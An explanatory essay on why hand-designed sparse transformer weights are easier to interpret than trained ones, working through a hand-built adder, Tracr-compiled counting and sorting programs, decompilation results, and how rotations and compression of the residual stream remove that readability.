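# Why hand-designed sparse transformer weights are easier to interpret than trained ones, and where the advantage fails

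## What transformer weights do and what it means to interpret them

A transformer is a type of neural network, and almost all current language models are transformers. It turns each token of its input (a word, a piece of a word, a single digit) into a list of numbers, then changes those lists layer by layer by multiplying and adding. Its weights are the numbers it multiplies by, which stay fixed while it runs. In most networks, an optimisation procedure such as gradient descent finds the weights by adjusting them all together until the outputs fit the training data. A person can also choose them by hand, or a compiler can derive them from a program. Papailiopoulos, who maintains a public contest for the smallest transformer that can add ten-digit numbers, keeps separate categories for "trained" weights, which a general-purpose algorithm has learned from data, and "hand-coded" weights, which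 someone has set analytically.

Interpreting weights means working out from them what the network computes and how. This tends to be easy with hand-designed weights, at least on small tasks, and very hard with trained ones. The blog post *pen is mightier than the gpu* (2026) describes a tiny hand-built transformer that adds two two-digit numbers. The builder included one weight, 2.0, to double the number in the slot that holds a digit and add the result to a slot for the sum of the units, and the weight does nothing else.

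Llama-7B, a language model from Meta, has about seven billion trained weights. *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that setting just one of them to zero reduced average accuracy on seven standard tests from 70% to 35%. Given the prompt "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model gave "cold" a probability of 81%. Without the weight, the most probable next word was "the", at 9%.

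That weight is an extreme case. When Yu and colleagues deleted 7,000 other large weights from the same model, accuracy fell by less than one point. Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, found the same kind of collapse in five models after deleting weights at positions from the earlier work, but no measurable effect in five others where they picked the weights by size alone. Most trained weights affect a model's output much less. Still, nobody chose what any of them would do, and the model uses the same weights whether it is answering a science question or finishing a story.

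### The residual stream, attention and the MLP

Both of these weights act on the residual stream, the vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. A transformer layer has an attention part and a part called the multi-layer perceptron, or MLP. If x is the stream before the layer, then, leaving out some rescaling steps,

x′ = x + Attention(x)

x″ = x′ + MLP(x′)

The final vector is the original token's vector plus everything the layers have added to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. What one layer adds stays there unless a later layer cancels it.

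The stream in the hand-built adder has three coordinates: a running total for the units, the digit itself, and a position marker that is −1 for units digits and +1 for everything else. For 17 + 25, the input is the four digits followed by an end token. The 7 enters as (0, 7, −1), the 1 as (0, 1, +1), and the end token as (0, 0, +1).

Attention moves information between positions. An attention layer consists of one or more heads that work in parallel, and each head has four weight matrices. Stack the residual vectors as the rows of a matrix x, one row per token, and a head computes

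A = softmax( (x W_Q)(x W_K)ᵀ / √d )

output = A x W_V W_O

Here d is the length of each query and key vector, and softmax turns a row of scores into positive shares that add up to 1. The query and key matrices, W_Q and W_K, determine how much each token draws from each other token. The value and output matrices, W_V and W_O, determine what the head copies from a source token and which coordinates it writes the result to. Elhage and colleagues stress that these jobs are separable, so one can study the routing and the copying independently.

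The adder leaves out W_O and the division by √d, which shortens the arithmetic. In the first layer, the only nonzero query weight is 10 and the only nonzero key weight is −10, and both act on the position marker. The end token's query is 10 × 1 = 10. The key of the 7 is −10 × −1 = 10, so their score is 100. The key of the 1 is −10, so its score is −100. After the softmax, the two units digits each get about half the attention and the other tokens get almost none. The head averages 7 and 5 to get 6, and the value weight of 2.0 turns the average back into a sum, 12. In the second layer, the key weight is +10, so the end token attends to the tens digits and to itself, because all three have the same marker. The average is (1 + 2 + 0) / 3 = 1, so the value weight has to be 3.0 to recover the sum, 3. The end token ends up as (12, 3, 1), and a few lines of Python outside the network carry the one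 and print 42.

The MLP works on each position separately:

MLP(x) = ReLU(x W_1 + b_1) W_2 + b_2

ReLU leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero. Each column of W_1, with its entry in the bias b_1, makes up one neuron, and W_2 sets where the neuron's output goes. Suppose the stream holds a digit between 0 and 9 and a flag that is either 0 or 1. A neuron with weights of 1 on the digit and 10 on the flag, and a bias of −10, acts as a gate, which passes the digit only when the flag is on. If the digit is 7 and the flag is on, the neuron computes 7 + 10 − 10 = 7. If the flag is off, it computes 7 − 10 = −3, and ReLU returns 0. A neuron with weights of 1 on two flags and a bias of −1 acts as a threshold, which outputs 1 only when both flags are on. *Building a Minimal Transformer for 10-digit Addition*, an account of another hand-set adder, uses two neurons together, with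 weights 1 and −1, to measure the size of an error. For an error of −3, they output 0 and 3, which add up to 3.

ReLU acts on each neuron separately, so the neurons are a natural set of coordinates for the inside of an MLP. The residual stream has no such set because, as Elhage and colleagues point out, you can rotate it and get exactly the same outputs if you also rotate every matrix that reads from or writes to it to match. Rotating the adder's residual stream would generally spread the lone 2.0 across all nine entries of its matrix. The network would still output 42, provided the Python readout undoes the rotation, but hardly anyone could tell from the weights that it adds.

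### Sparse weights, sparse activations and small circuits

"Sparse" has several meanings in this field. Weight sparsity is the share of weights that are exactly zero. The adder's six matrices have 54 entries in total, 48 of them zero, so its weight sparsity is about 89%.

Activation sparsity means that most of the values a network computes on any given input are zero. The adder has little of it, and its final vector, (12, 3, 1), has no zeros. A trained MLP can easily have all nonzero weights but sparse activations, because ReLU sets most neurons to zero on most tokens. Sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for studying trained models, are designed to find sparse descriptions of activations. They re-describe a dense vector as a sum of a few items from a very large dictionary, and leave the model's weights as dense as before.

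A circuit is a subset of a network's nodes and connections that is said to carry out one behaviour. In the adder, the circuit for the units sum has three weights: 10, −10 and 2. In a large trained model, a single node may be a whole attention head with millions of weights, so a circuit drawn as five boxes can still contain millions of weights. Setting most weights to zero guarantees few connections between neurons and residual coordinates. It guarantees few connections between meaningful things only if the neurons and coordinates stand for meaningful things. Researchers train language models to have mostly zero weights partly in the hope that they will.

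### More features than dimensions

Ordinary trained networks may be hard to interpret because they can represent more features than they have dimensions. A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, such as a passage being in French. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained small networks to compress a list of features into a shorter vector and then recover the list. The networks kept only as many features as the vector had dimensions when the features were active most of the time. When the features were rare, the networks stored extra ones in directions that weren't perpendicular to each other, which is called superposition.

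The smallest interesting case has three features in two dimensions. If they are equally important and equally rare, the best arrangement is an equilateral triangle, with directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). The network reads a feature back by multiplying the vector by that feature's direction, entry by entry, and adding the results. When only feature 1 is on, the vector is (1, 0), which gives 1 for feature 1 and −0.5 for each of the others. ReLU turns the negative values into zeros, so the recovery is perfect. When features 1 and 2 are both on, the vector is (0.5, 0.87), and each of the two gives 0.5 instead of 1. Fitting a third feature into two dimensions causes this error, but it is still worthwhile as long as the features seldom occur together.

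Superposition of features also affects the weights. In the triangle, every feature has a connection of −0.5 to every other one, purely because their directions overlap. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025), an informal, preliminary note, calls these interference weights. They really are in the network, but they add error or at best do no good. In the more realistic of the note's toy models, they overlap in size with useful weights, so ignoring small weights would not separate the two. The note also describes a network that has to double two different features with only one dimension to hold them. It stores the features in opposite directions, and a single weight of 2 doubles both. The 2.0 in the hand-built adder has only one function, so a weight's value doesn't show how many functions it has.

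Neurons that respond to several unrelated concepts are common in full-size language models, but it is not settled how much of this comes from superposition. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that such neurons can also arise when there is enough room for every feature.

### What there is to know about a weight

Asking what a weight does can mean asking what operation it performs, what the quantity it carries represents, or what role it plays in the behaviour of the whole network. A reader can know the answer to one of these questions and nothing about the other two.

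A weight's position in its matrix determines its operation, so we can read off the operation in any network, dense or sparse. For example, the critical weight in Llama-7B is in an early layer, in the matrix that corresponds to W_2. It multiplies the output of hidden neuron 7003 and adds the product to residual coordinate 3968. This describes the operation completely but does little to help us interpret the weight.

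The adder's builder can tell us that the quantity in coordinate 1 stands for the digit. In Llama-7B, Yu and colleagues found that the weight produces an exceptionally large activation, which persists through the rest of the model at the same size and position whatever the prompt. Because this activation doesn't vary with the prompt, it doesn't represent anything in the text. Earlier researchers described activations of this kind as bias terms, and that may be the best description available.

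Even in designed weights, a weight's role depends on the rest of the network. The adder's 2.0 is correct only because the attention splits evenly between two tokens, and its counterpart in the next layer is 3.0 only because the attention there includes a third token. This dependence is much more complicated in trained models. Elhage and colleagues note in their 2021 framework that a weight can be zero because another head already does the same job. They also found heads whose shared weights produce side effects. If one head makes both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" more likely, it must also make "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely, because the routing and the copying each handle only part of the phrase.

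Someone who knows all the operations and quantities may still not grasp the role. For transformers with a single attention layer and no MLP, Elhage and colleagues rewrote the weights as direct effects of tokens on tokens, so that every entry had a plain meaning. But with a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, one such matrix has 2.5 billion entries. They compare this to understanding a giant linear regression, where the algorithm is no mystery but nobody can hold it all in their head.

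### Ablation and faithfulness

The usual way to test a claim about a weight is ablation, which means setting the weight or an activation to zero or to its average and seeing what changes. For the adder, one can do this on paper. If the 2.0 is set to zero, the units total stays at 0, so the answer to 17 + 25 becomes 30. If it is set to 1.0, the total is 6 and the answer becomes 36.

After zeroing the weight in Llama-7B, Yu and colleagues restored by hand the large activation it normally produces. Average accuracy rose from 35% to about 50%, recovering about 42% of the loss. The activation therefore explains part of the weight's effect, but more than half comes from something else. They also found that without the weight, the model gives much more probability to very common words and punctuation, about twice as much to "the" and ten times as much to the comma.

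Ablation can make a component look useless because another one compensates for its loss, and it can remove an ability that the component is needed for but doesn't contain. When Subramanian and colleagues trained only the 4,096 largest weights of the language model OLMo-1B, accuracy on a science test fell from 61% to 26%, about the level of guessing. Training the same number of randomly chosen weights instead, in the layers that contain most of the largest ones, raised it to 64%. I think this is a reason not to assume that a skill is stored in the weights it depends on.

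I

n all such tests the standard is faithfulness: the degree to which an explanation describes what the network itself computes, not only its outputs on a test. "It sums the units, sums the tens and carries" and "it looks the answer up in a memorised table" both predict 42 for 17 + 25. Only the account in terms of sums predicts 36 when someone changes the 2.0 to 1.0.

The check is weaker for trained models. Researchers often accept a circuit if it recovers the model's performance on a chosen set of inputs, but Barez and colleagues warn that such a circuit may capture only part of the computation and that its sufficiency can be hard to establish. There is usually no known correct explanation to compare it with. Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) built Tracr, a compiler that turns readable programs into transformer weights, partly so that researchers could compare an interpretability method's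 results with the original program.

### Why designed weights might be easier to read

The simplest explanation for why hand-designed sparse weights are easier to interpret is that they create few connections. If most weights are zero, each quantity depends on only a handful of others, and a reader can trace it back by hand. Another explanation is that the weights take few values. A weight that can only be −1, 0 or +1 subtracts, ignores or adds its input, but with a weight of 0.3817, it is unclear how much the decimals matter.

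Hand-designed weights may instead be easier to interpret because their coordinates are known. Lindner and colleagues' compiler labels every coordinate and gives each program variable its own part of the residual stream, so a reader knows what each number represents. Or the advantage may come from having a written specification. A reader who already has the program only needs to check that the weights implement it, which is much easier than discovering an unknown program from the weights alone.

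The two-digit adder has all of these advantages at once: six nonzero weights with four distinct values, three named coordinates, and an addition method taught in primary school. Studying it alone therefore cannot show which advantage matters. Other networks have some of these advantages without the others. A language model trained to have mostly zero weights has few connections, but no labels or specification. A compiled program with rotated coordinates still has its specification, but most of its zeros are gone.

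## A counting program compiled into transformer weights

Setting weights by hand gets tedious beyond a few dozen. Lindner and colleagues' compiler, Tracr, derives them from a short program instead, without training. One example program computes, at each position in a string, the fraction of letters so far that are "x". For "xacx", the answers are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. The compiled program is small enough to follow weight by weight. A compiler can also produce hundreds of thousands of such models, so researchers can test how readable the weights are to someone who isn't told what the coordinates mean.

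### The RASP language

Tracr's programs are written in RASP (Restricted Access Sequence Processing Language), which Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2021) introduced in *Thinking Like Transformers*. The restrictions prevent programmers from writing operations that a transformer couldn't perform. Every variable is a sequence with one value for each position in the input. RASP has two built-in variables, `tokens` (the input itself) and `indices` (the position numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on).

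An elementwise operation changes the value at each position without using values from any other position. For example, `tokens == "x"` turns "xacx" into 1, 0, 0, 1. In a transformer, an MLP performs these operations.

A select-aggregate operation corresponds to an attention head, and it is the only way to move information between positions. `select` compares every position with every other and produces a grid of yes-or-no values. For each position, `aggregate` then averages the values at the positions marked yes. If every position selects itself and everything before it, `aggregate` turns 10, 20, 30 into 10, 15, 20.

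RASP has no loops whose length depends on the input, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers. Weiss and colleagues used RASP programs to work out how many layers and heads a task needs, and left the conversion into weights to later work.

The counting program has three lines:

```
is_x = (tokens == "x")
prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

`is_x` marks each x with a 1 and every other token with a 0, and `prevs` makes each position select itself and all earlier ones. `frac_prevs` averages the marks over the selected positions, which gives the fraction of tokens up to that position that are x.

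### Six steps from program to weights

The user first has to fix the vocabulary and the maximum input length. In the example, the vocabulary is the letters a, b, c and x, and the maximum length is five positions. Tracr then compiles the program in six steps.

1. It draws the program as a graph, with a node for each operation and arrows from the values that the operation needs.
2. It lists every value that each node could produce. The list is always finite, because the vocabulary and the length are. For `is_x`, it is just 0 and 1.
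3. It turns each node into a block of weights, using a library of hand-engineered templates. Elementwise operations become MLPs and select-aggregate operations become attention heads.
4. It assigns the blocks to layers so that each block comes after the ones it depends on. It uses rules of thumb for this, so some models have more layers than they need.
5. It gives every variable its own coordinates in the residual stream, which no other variable can use in any layer, and stacks the blocks into a complete model.
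6. It converts the model into ordinary weight matrices.

Before the last compilation step, the model is written in Craft, an intermediate language that Lindner and colleagues describe as a small linear algebra library with named dimensions. A weight that connects `tokens:x` to `is_x` in Craft connects one numbered row to one numbered column in the final matrices, and a reader needs the compiler's list of names to know what that row and column represent.

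### Why twelve of the fourteen coordinates hold input

The compiled counting program has a residual stream of 14 coordinates, 12 of which only hold the input, because of how Tracr stores variables. A categorical variable gets one coordinate for each value it can take, with a 1 in the coordinate for the current value and 0 in the others. A numerical variable gets a single coordinate, which holds the number.

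Tokens and positions take up most of the coordinates because they are categorical. Going by the compiler's code, six of the 12 input coordinates are for tokens (the four letters, a marker that starts every sequence and a padding marker), five are for positions, and one always holds the number 1. The other two coordinates in the stream hold the numerical variables `is_x` and `frac_prevs`, which are the only variables the model writes there. `prevs` doesn't need a coordinate because it exists only as an attention pattern.

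At the "a" in "xacx", the stream starts with a 1 in `tokens:a`, `indices:1` and the constant coordinate, and zeros everywhere else. No layer reads `tokens:a`, `tokens:b` or `tokens:c`. They are there because Tracr gives every token a coordinate, even if the program doesn't need to tell it apart from the others.

### The weights that do the counting

The model has two attention layers and two MLP layers, which alternate. The first attention layer and the last MLP layer do nothing. They exist only because Tracr's architecture always starts with attention and pairs each attention layer with an MLP.

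The first MLP computes `is_x` with one neuron. One weight of 1 connects `tokens:x` to the neuron, and another connects the neuron to `is_x`. The neuron outputs ReLU(1) = 1 at an x and 0 at any other letter.

The second attention layer does the averaging. Its query and key matrices multiply together into a single 14 × 14 matrix, which gives a score for each pair of a query coordinate and a key coordinate. This is the part of the matrix that deals with positions, with a row for each position that is looking and a column for each position it might look at:

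```
100    0    0    0    0
100  100    0    0    0
100  100  100    0    0
100  100  100  100    0
100  100  100  100  100
```

The triangle is the "<=" in the program. The matrix has one other nonzero entry, a 50, which connects the constant coordinate to the start marker. It is needed because a RASP selector can select nothing, but an attention head must always attend to something, since its softmax shares add up to 1. This entry gives the start marker a score of 50 from every position. If a position selects any letters, each has a score of 100 and outweighs the marker by a factor of e⁵⁰, or about 5 × 10²¹. If it selects none, the marker gets nearly all the attention.

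At the "c", the scores are 100 for the first x, the a and the c, 0 for the last x and 50 for the marker. The first three letters therefore each get a third of the attention. A final weight of 1 writes the average of `is_x` over them to `frac_prevs`: (1 + 0 + 0) / 3 = 1/3.

| Position | Letter | `is_x` | Attends to | `frac_prevs` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | x | 1 | x | 1 |
| 1 | a | 0 | x, a | 1/2 |
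| 2 | c | 0 | x, a, c | 1/3 |
| 3 | x | 1 | x, a, c, x | 1/2 |

Counted this way, the whole computation uses 19 nonzero numbers: two in the MLP, 16 in the combined query-key matrix and one in the combined value-output matrix. Each is 1, 50 or 100.

A reader who understands the weights can predict the effect of changing one. If the MLP's first weight moves from `tokens:x` to `tokens:a`, the model computes the fraction of a's, and the answers become 0, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4. If instead the 50 becomes 100, every position also attends to the start marker, which acts as an extra letter that isn't an x, and the answers become 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and 2/5.

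### A program that sorts numbers

Tracr's sorting program is designed to use this second effect. To sort a list that has no duplicates, it counts how many numbers are smaller than each number, then moves that number to the position given by the count.

The program sorts the list 30, 10, 20 by counting how many numbers are smaller than each one. For 30, the count is two. The first attention head makes 30 attend equally to those two numbers and to the start marker, and reads a value of 1 from the marker and 0 from everything else, so its output is 1/3. In general the output is x = 1/(1 + w), where w is the count, so the next MLP computes 1/x − 1 to recover the count, which is 2 here. In the second attention layer, each position attends to the number whose count equals that position and copies it. Position 0 copies 10, position 1 copies 20 and position 2 copies 30.

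The MLP in this program is harder to read than the one that computes `is_x`. ReLU neurons can't divide, so Tracr approximates 1/x − 1 with a kind of lookup table. The first layer sorts the input into buckets around the values that can occur (1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on), and the second assigns an output to each bucket. Because no single weight performs the division, a reader can interpret the block as a whole but has to know that it is a table.

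Duplicates cause a different problem. Two equal numbers have the same count, so they would be assigned the same position. Weiss and colleagues break ties by selecting a number if it is smaller, or if it is equal and comes earlier. Tracr cannot compile this "or" directly because an attention head adds scores. A token that meets both conditions would score 2, and a token that meets only one would score 1. After multiplication by 100, the softmax would give almost no weight to the token that scored 1. Lindner and colleagues prove that, when the two conditions use separate variables, no choice of attention weights avoids this except in special cases. Their own sorting program for duplicates prevents ties by adding a small multiple of each number's position to the number.

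### What the zeros contribute and what the labels contribute

The counting program is easy to read partly because of its zero weights. The only weight into `frac_prevs` comes from `is_x`, which is fed by a single neuron that reads only `tokens:x`. A reader can therefore trace the answer back to the input in three steps. The zeros also mean that a, b and c can affect the answer only by taking up a position.

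The labels here aren't essential for interpreting the weights. If someone deleted the names and shuffled the 14 coordinates, the zeros would remain, and the input names would be easy to recover because each letter switches on its own coordinate. A reader who knows which coordinate is `tokens:x` can then see from the two weights of 1 that another coordinate is a copy of it, and from the attention head that a third is a running average. In the sorting program, the name `target_pos` saves more work because it explains what the count is for, but a reader could also work this out from the next attention layer, which compares the count with positions.

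Names can also convey a purpose that isn't in the weights. Lindner and colleagues reuse the counting program to check brackets by subtracting the fraction of closing brackets so far from the fraction of opening ones. The weights are the same kind as before, and nothing in the counting block alone shows that it is part of a bracket checker.

The zeros, though, come from the same decision as the labels, so it is hard to credit the zeros themselves for making the weights easier to read. The matrices are sparse because each variable has its own coordinates and each block reads and writes only the variables it needs. Lindner and colleagues attribute the ease of reading to this arrangement.

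### Recovering programs without the labels

Thurnherr and Riesen (2024), in *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, trained a transformer to recover RASP programs from their compiled weights. Baker (2023) had worked on the same problem in a master's thesis, *Inverse Tracr*. Thurnherr and Riesen generated random RASP programs and compiled them to make a dataset of about 533,000 pairs of programs and weights. The programs had 5 to 12 lines, and the models had 8 to 42 weight matrices. The decompiler was adapted from OpenAI's speech-to-text system Whisper. Its input included the sparse weights and each matrix's shape, type and place in the model, but not the coordinate names or the source program.

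They tested it on 1,000 new programs in two ways:

| | Decompiler writes the whole program | Decompiler sees the correct program up to each prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Identical to the source | 26% | 30% |
| Same outputs as the source | 73% | 41% |
| Compiles | 91% | 60% |

Most of the results get worse when the decompiler is given the correct program, probably because there are often several equally good ways to write a program. For instance, if two variables don't depend on each other, either can come first. A decompiler that is given its own earlier lines can stay consistent with them, while one that is given only the original program's lines may mix two versions.

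Some of the mismatches are harmless. In one case the decompiler wrote "x if x > 0, else 0" where the original had the absolute value of x. The two are equivalent because x was a count, which is never negative. According to *Decompiling Tracr Transformers*, a blog post about the project, equivalent programs mostly differed from the originals in the order of operations or in small functions like this one. When the decompiler wrote the whole program, 9% of the programs didn't compile and about another 18% ran but computed something else. According to the post, even faulty programs were often mostly right and still gave some idea of how information flowed through the model.

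The 73% probably overstates how often the decompiler found the actual mechanism, because two programs can produce the same outputs in different ways. In a sample of 10,000 random programs from the dataset, about 60% gave the same outputs as at least one other program on 1,000 test inputs. Requiring an exact match gives safer evidence but is too strict, since the absolute-value example would be counted as an error. The rate of faithful recovery should be between 26% and 73%.

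It's also not clear that the decompiler worked without labels. Tracr arranges its coordinates in a fixed order, and the decompiler, trained on half a million solved examples, may well have learned that order, which would amount to learning the labels. Shuffling the coordinates of each compiled model before training and testing would show how much the decompiler depends on the order.

People have managed a similar task without solved examples. In February 2026, the trading firm Jane Street published a neural network as a puzzle, with no description or training code. *Reverse Engineering Jane Street's Neural Network* (2026) recounts how one solver recovered the hidden message directly from the weights. The network had 2,721 linear layers with integer weights. It wasn't a transformer, and it was made to be solved, but it suggests that deliberately built weights can be readable to someone who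 starts with no labels.

### Adding labels to trained weights

In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) took small transformers trained in the normal way, whose residual coordinates have no individual meaning, and rewrote their weights in coordinates that do.

The rewriting works because everything in the residual stream ultimately comes from tokens and positions. Huang and colleagues multiply a head's query and key matrices by the matrices that turn tokens and positions into vectors. This gives a table of how strongly each token or position attends to each other one, regardless of the coordinates the model uses internally. They do this for every path through the network and get a program in a dialect of RASP. If the model's layer normalisation (a step that rescales the residual vector) can be replaced by a fixed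 linear operation, the program computes exactly what the model does.

Even with labels, the program for one four-layer model, trained to find the most frequent character in a string, was too long to read, at 16,201,616 lines. Huang and colleagues then removed every part that made little difference to the model's answers, which left three lines. One attention operation averages the tokens to get the share of each character, and the output picks the largest. This is much the same as Tracr's counting program, applied to all characters at once. The program for a one-layer model trained on the same task shrank from 56 lines to an equivalent three.

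The method worked only on models that could handle inputs longer than those they were trained on. Huang and colleagues trained their models on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested them on inputs of up to 150. They counted a decompilation as successful if the short program agreed with the model on at least 90% of inputs. The method succeeded on all eight algorithmic tasks where a model handled the longer inputs, and on nine of the 14 formal languages (sets of strings defined by exact rules) where the model did. It failed on all three tasks and all three languages where no model handled them. Huang and colleagues suggest that the models that failed on longer inputs rely on tangled shortcuts for which no short program exists.

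Together with Thurnherr and Riesen's results, this suggests that zero weights help a reader more than labels do, provided the zeros are between meaningful quantities. When each variable has its own coordinate, a reader can often work out the labels from which weights are zero. A fully labelled program with 16 million lines is no use until most of them are removed. But Huang and colleagues could prune to three readable lines only because they had first found coordinates in which the remaining lines were meaningful.

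### How far compiled models resemble real ones

A RASP program shows one way for a transformer to do a task, but a trained transformer may learn another. Weiss and colleagues trained transformers on several tasks for which they had written programs. For counting how often each token occurs, the trained attention pattern was very similar to the program's. For reversing a string, the head that fetches each letter from the opposite end behaved as in the program, but an earlier head seemed to compute the string's length differently. On three harder tasks, they also trained the models to imitate the programs' attention patterns. The models learned the patterns and got over 99% of answers right. So transformers can learn these solutions, even if training doesn't always lead to them.

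Lindner and colleagues list further differences between compiled and real models. Tracr leaves out layer normalisation, which nearly all language models have. Layer normalisation makes a model harder to read because it rescales each vector, so every coordinate depends on the size of all the others. RASP's attention is all or nothing, while real heads can attend to some tokens a little more than others. RASP programs also produce definite answers, whereas language models produce probabilities, and many of their components only make certain words somewhat more or less likely. Some of these limits are specific to Tracr. For example, *ALTA*, a later language and compiler from Google DeepMind, adds loops. But Lindner and colleagues don't expect anyone to compile a full language model.

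For this reason they regard success on compiled models as "a minimum bar rather than a full validation" for interpretability tools. A tool that fails on a 14-coordinate model with a known program is unlikely to be reliable on a larger one, but success may only mean that the tool exploits the tidy coordinates. A tool might also fail on compiled models and still work on trained ones, if it depends on some property that compiled models lack.

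To put known programs inside more realistic weights, researchers now often start from Tracr models and retrain them. A procedure from the InterpBench benchmark trains an ordinary-looking transformer to carry out the same steps as the compiled one, and penalises it for using any other components. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) uses 84 circuits made this way, with 163 labelled components, to test how well AI agents can explain what each component does.

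The retraining is unreliable, though. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) describes an attempt to add 30 new programs to the benchmark. For 21 of them, the retrained transformer failed to reproduce the program's behavior, and another took too long to compile, leaving eight.

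## The same programs after their coordinates are mixed or compressed

Lindner and colleagues point out that rotating a compiled program's coordinates is enough to disguise it. The outputs stay the same, but most of the zeros in its weights disappear. How sparse a network's weights are therefore depends on the choice of coordinates as well as on what the network computes.

### Rotating the residual stream

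Let R be a matrix that rotates the residual stream. Its transpose Rᵀ rotates it back, so R Rᵀ is the identity matrix, which changes nothing. Four steps put a whole model into the new coordinates:

1. Multiply the vectors for tokens and positions by R, so that the stream starts as xR instead of x.
2. Replace every matrix W that reads from the stream (W_Q, W_K, W_V and W_1) with RᵀW.
3. Replace every matrix W that writes to the stream (W_O and W_2) with WR, and the bias b_2 with b_2R.
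4. Multiply the final vector by Rᵀ before reading out the answer.

A head's queries are now (xR)(RᵀW_Q) = xW_Q, exactly as before. The same cancellation happens for the keys, the values and the inputs to the neurons, so the attention pattern and the neurons' outputs don't change either. Where a layer used to add a vector y to the stream, it now adds yR, and

xR + yR = (x + y)R

The next layer therefore receives the old stream, rotated, and the argument repeats up to the last layer, where Rᵀ undoes the rotation.

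The last step of the counting program shows what happens to the weights. It copies the average of `is_x` to `frac_prevs`. For those two coordinates alone, the combined value-output matrix has a single 1:

```
0  1
0  0
```

A 45-degree rotation uses this R:

```
 0.71  0.71
-0.71  0.71
```

Multiplying the first matrix by Rᵀ on the left and R on the right gives four entries of size 0.5:

```
-0.5  0.5
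-0.5  0.5
```

The new matrix does the same job. A 1 in `is_x` used to be the vector (1, 0) and is now (0.71, 0.71). The new matrix turns this into (−0.71, 0.71), the rotated version of (0, 1), which used to represent a 1 in `frac_prevs`. But neither coordinate has a meaning by itself any more. Rotating all 14 coordinates by arbitrary angles would generally turn the program's 19 nonzero numbers into 420, with 14 for each of the two MLP weights and 196 for each of the two combined attention matrices.

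Engineers also rotate trained language models. *SliceGPT* (2024) compresses a model by rotating its residual stream and then deleting rows and columns from its weight matrices, and *QuaRot* (2024) uses rotations to store a model's numbers in four bits each.

Still, a rotation only confuses a reader who looks at one matrix at a time. It changes E, the matrix that turns tokens into vectors, into ER, and the query matrix W_Q into RᵀW_Q. The rotation cancels when the two are multiplied, since ER RᵀW_Q = EW_Q. Huang and colleagues' method for turning trained models into RASP programs starts from products like this, so it should get the same tables from a rotated Tracr model as from the original.

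### What a rotation cannot mix

Rotating the activations inside an MLP can change what the network computes, because ReLU acts on each neuron separately. Suppose two neurons receive 1 and −1. ReLU turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). If we first rotate the pair by 45 degrees, we get (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0).

In general, only two changes can be made to ReLU neurons without changing what the network computes. The neurons can be reordered, or a neuron's incoming weights and bias can be multiplied by a positive number and its outgoing weights divided by the same number. For example, the neuron that computes `is_x` has incoming and outgoing weights of 1 and 1, but 4 and 0.25 would work equally well. Neither change creates or removes a zero.

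Attention heads allow much more mixing. For any invertible matrix M, we can replace W_Q with W_Q M and W_K with W_K(M⁻¹)ᵀ. The scores stay the same because M and M⁻¹ meet in the middle and cancel:

(xW_Q M)(xW_K(M⁻¹)ᵀ)ᵀ = xW_Q M M⁻¹ W_Kᵀxᵀ = (xW_Q)(xW_K)ᵀ

The value and output matrices have the same freedom because, as *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) explains, only the products W_Q W_Kᵀ and W_V W_O determine what a head does. In the first layer of the two-digit adder, the query weight of 10 and the key weight of −10 could just as well be 1 and −100. Many language models restrict this freedom by rotating queries and keys through an angle that depends on the token's position. Even in these models, according to *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026), one can scale a head's queries up and its keys down by the same factor.

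Normalisation layers, which Tracr leaves out, restrict rotations of the residual stream. RMSNorm, the type in Llama 2 and many other open models, divides each vector by the root mean square of its entries. Rotations don't affect this step because they preserve a vector's length. But RMSNorm then multiplies each coordinate by its own learned gain, and a rotation mixes coordinates with different gains. *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* (Sweeney, 2026) proves that if the gains distinguish every pair of coordinates, the only rotations or reflections that still work are those that reorder coordinates and flip their signs. LayerNorm, which GPT-2 uses, also subtracts the average of the coordinates, so it allows only reordering and flipping all the signs at once.

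In Sweeney's tests on seven models, permitted changes moved the output scores by about 0.0001 at most. Flipping the signs of individual coordinates in GPT-2 moved them by more than 100.

But these restrictions are easy to remove. One can multiply the gains into the matrices that read from the stream, and *SliceGPT* folds LayerNorm's mean subtraction into the matrices that write to the stream. The stream can then be rotated in any way without changing the model's output, so the gains make a coordinate identifiable without giving it a meaning.

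### Compressing Tracr's programs

Compressing the stream into fewer dimensions is a more serious change than rotating it, because features then have to overlap or drop out. Lindner and colleagues compressed the counting and sorting programs by training a single matrix W while keeping all other weights frozen. W has a row for each original coordinate and a column for each new one. Every layer writes to the smaller stream through W and reads from it through Wᵀ.

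The training minimised the sum of two losses. The first compares the compressed model's answers with the original's. The second compares their intermediate steps:

L_layer = Σᵢ (hᵢ(x) − ĥᵢ(x))²

Here hᵢ(x) is the output of layer i in the original model, and ĥᵢ(x) is the output of the same layer in the compressed one.

The counting model shrank from 14 dimensions to six without getting noticeably worse at its task. Below six, its performance dropped. Lindner and colleagues examined what W had learned in a version with eight dimensions. W had discarded the coordinates for a, b and c, which the program never reads. `tokens:x`, `is_x` and `frac_prevs` mostly had dimensions to themselves, though `tokens:x` and `is_x` overlapped somewhat, probably because they hold nearly the same information. The position coordinates shared dimensions. As in the toy models of superposition, sharing does little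 harm because a token is never in two positions at once.

Principal component analysis, a standard compression method, did worse at picking out what the program needs. It keeps the directions in which the activations vary most, whether or not any layer uses them.

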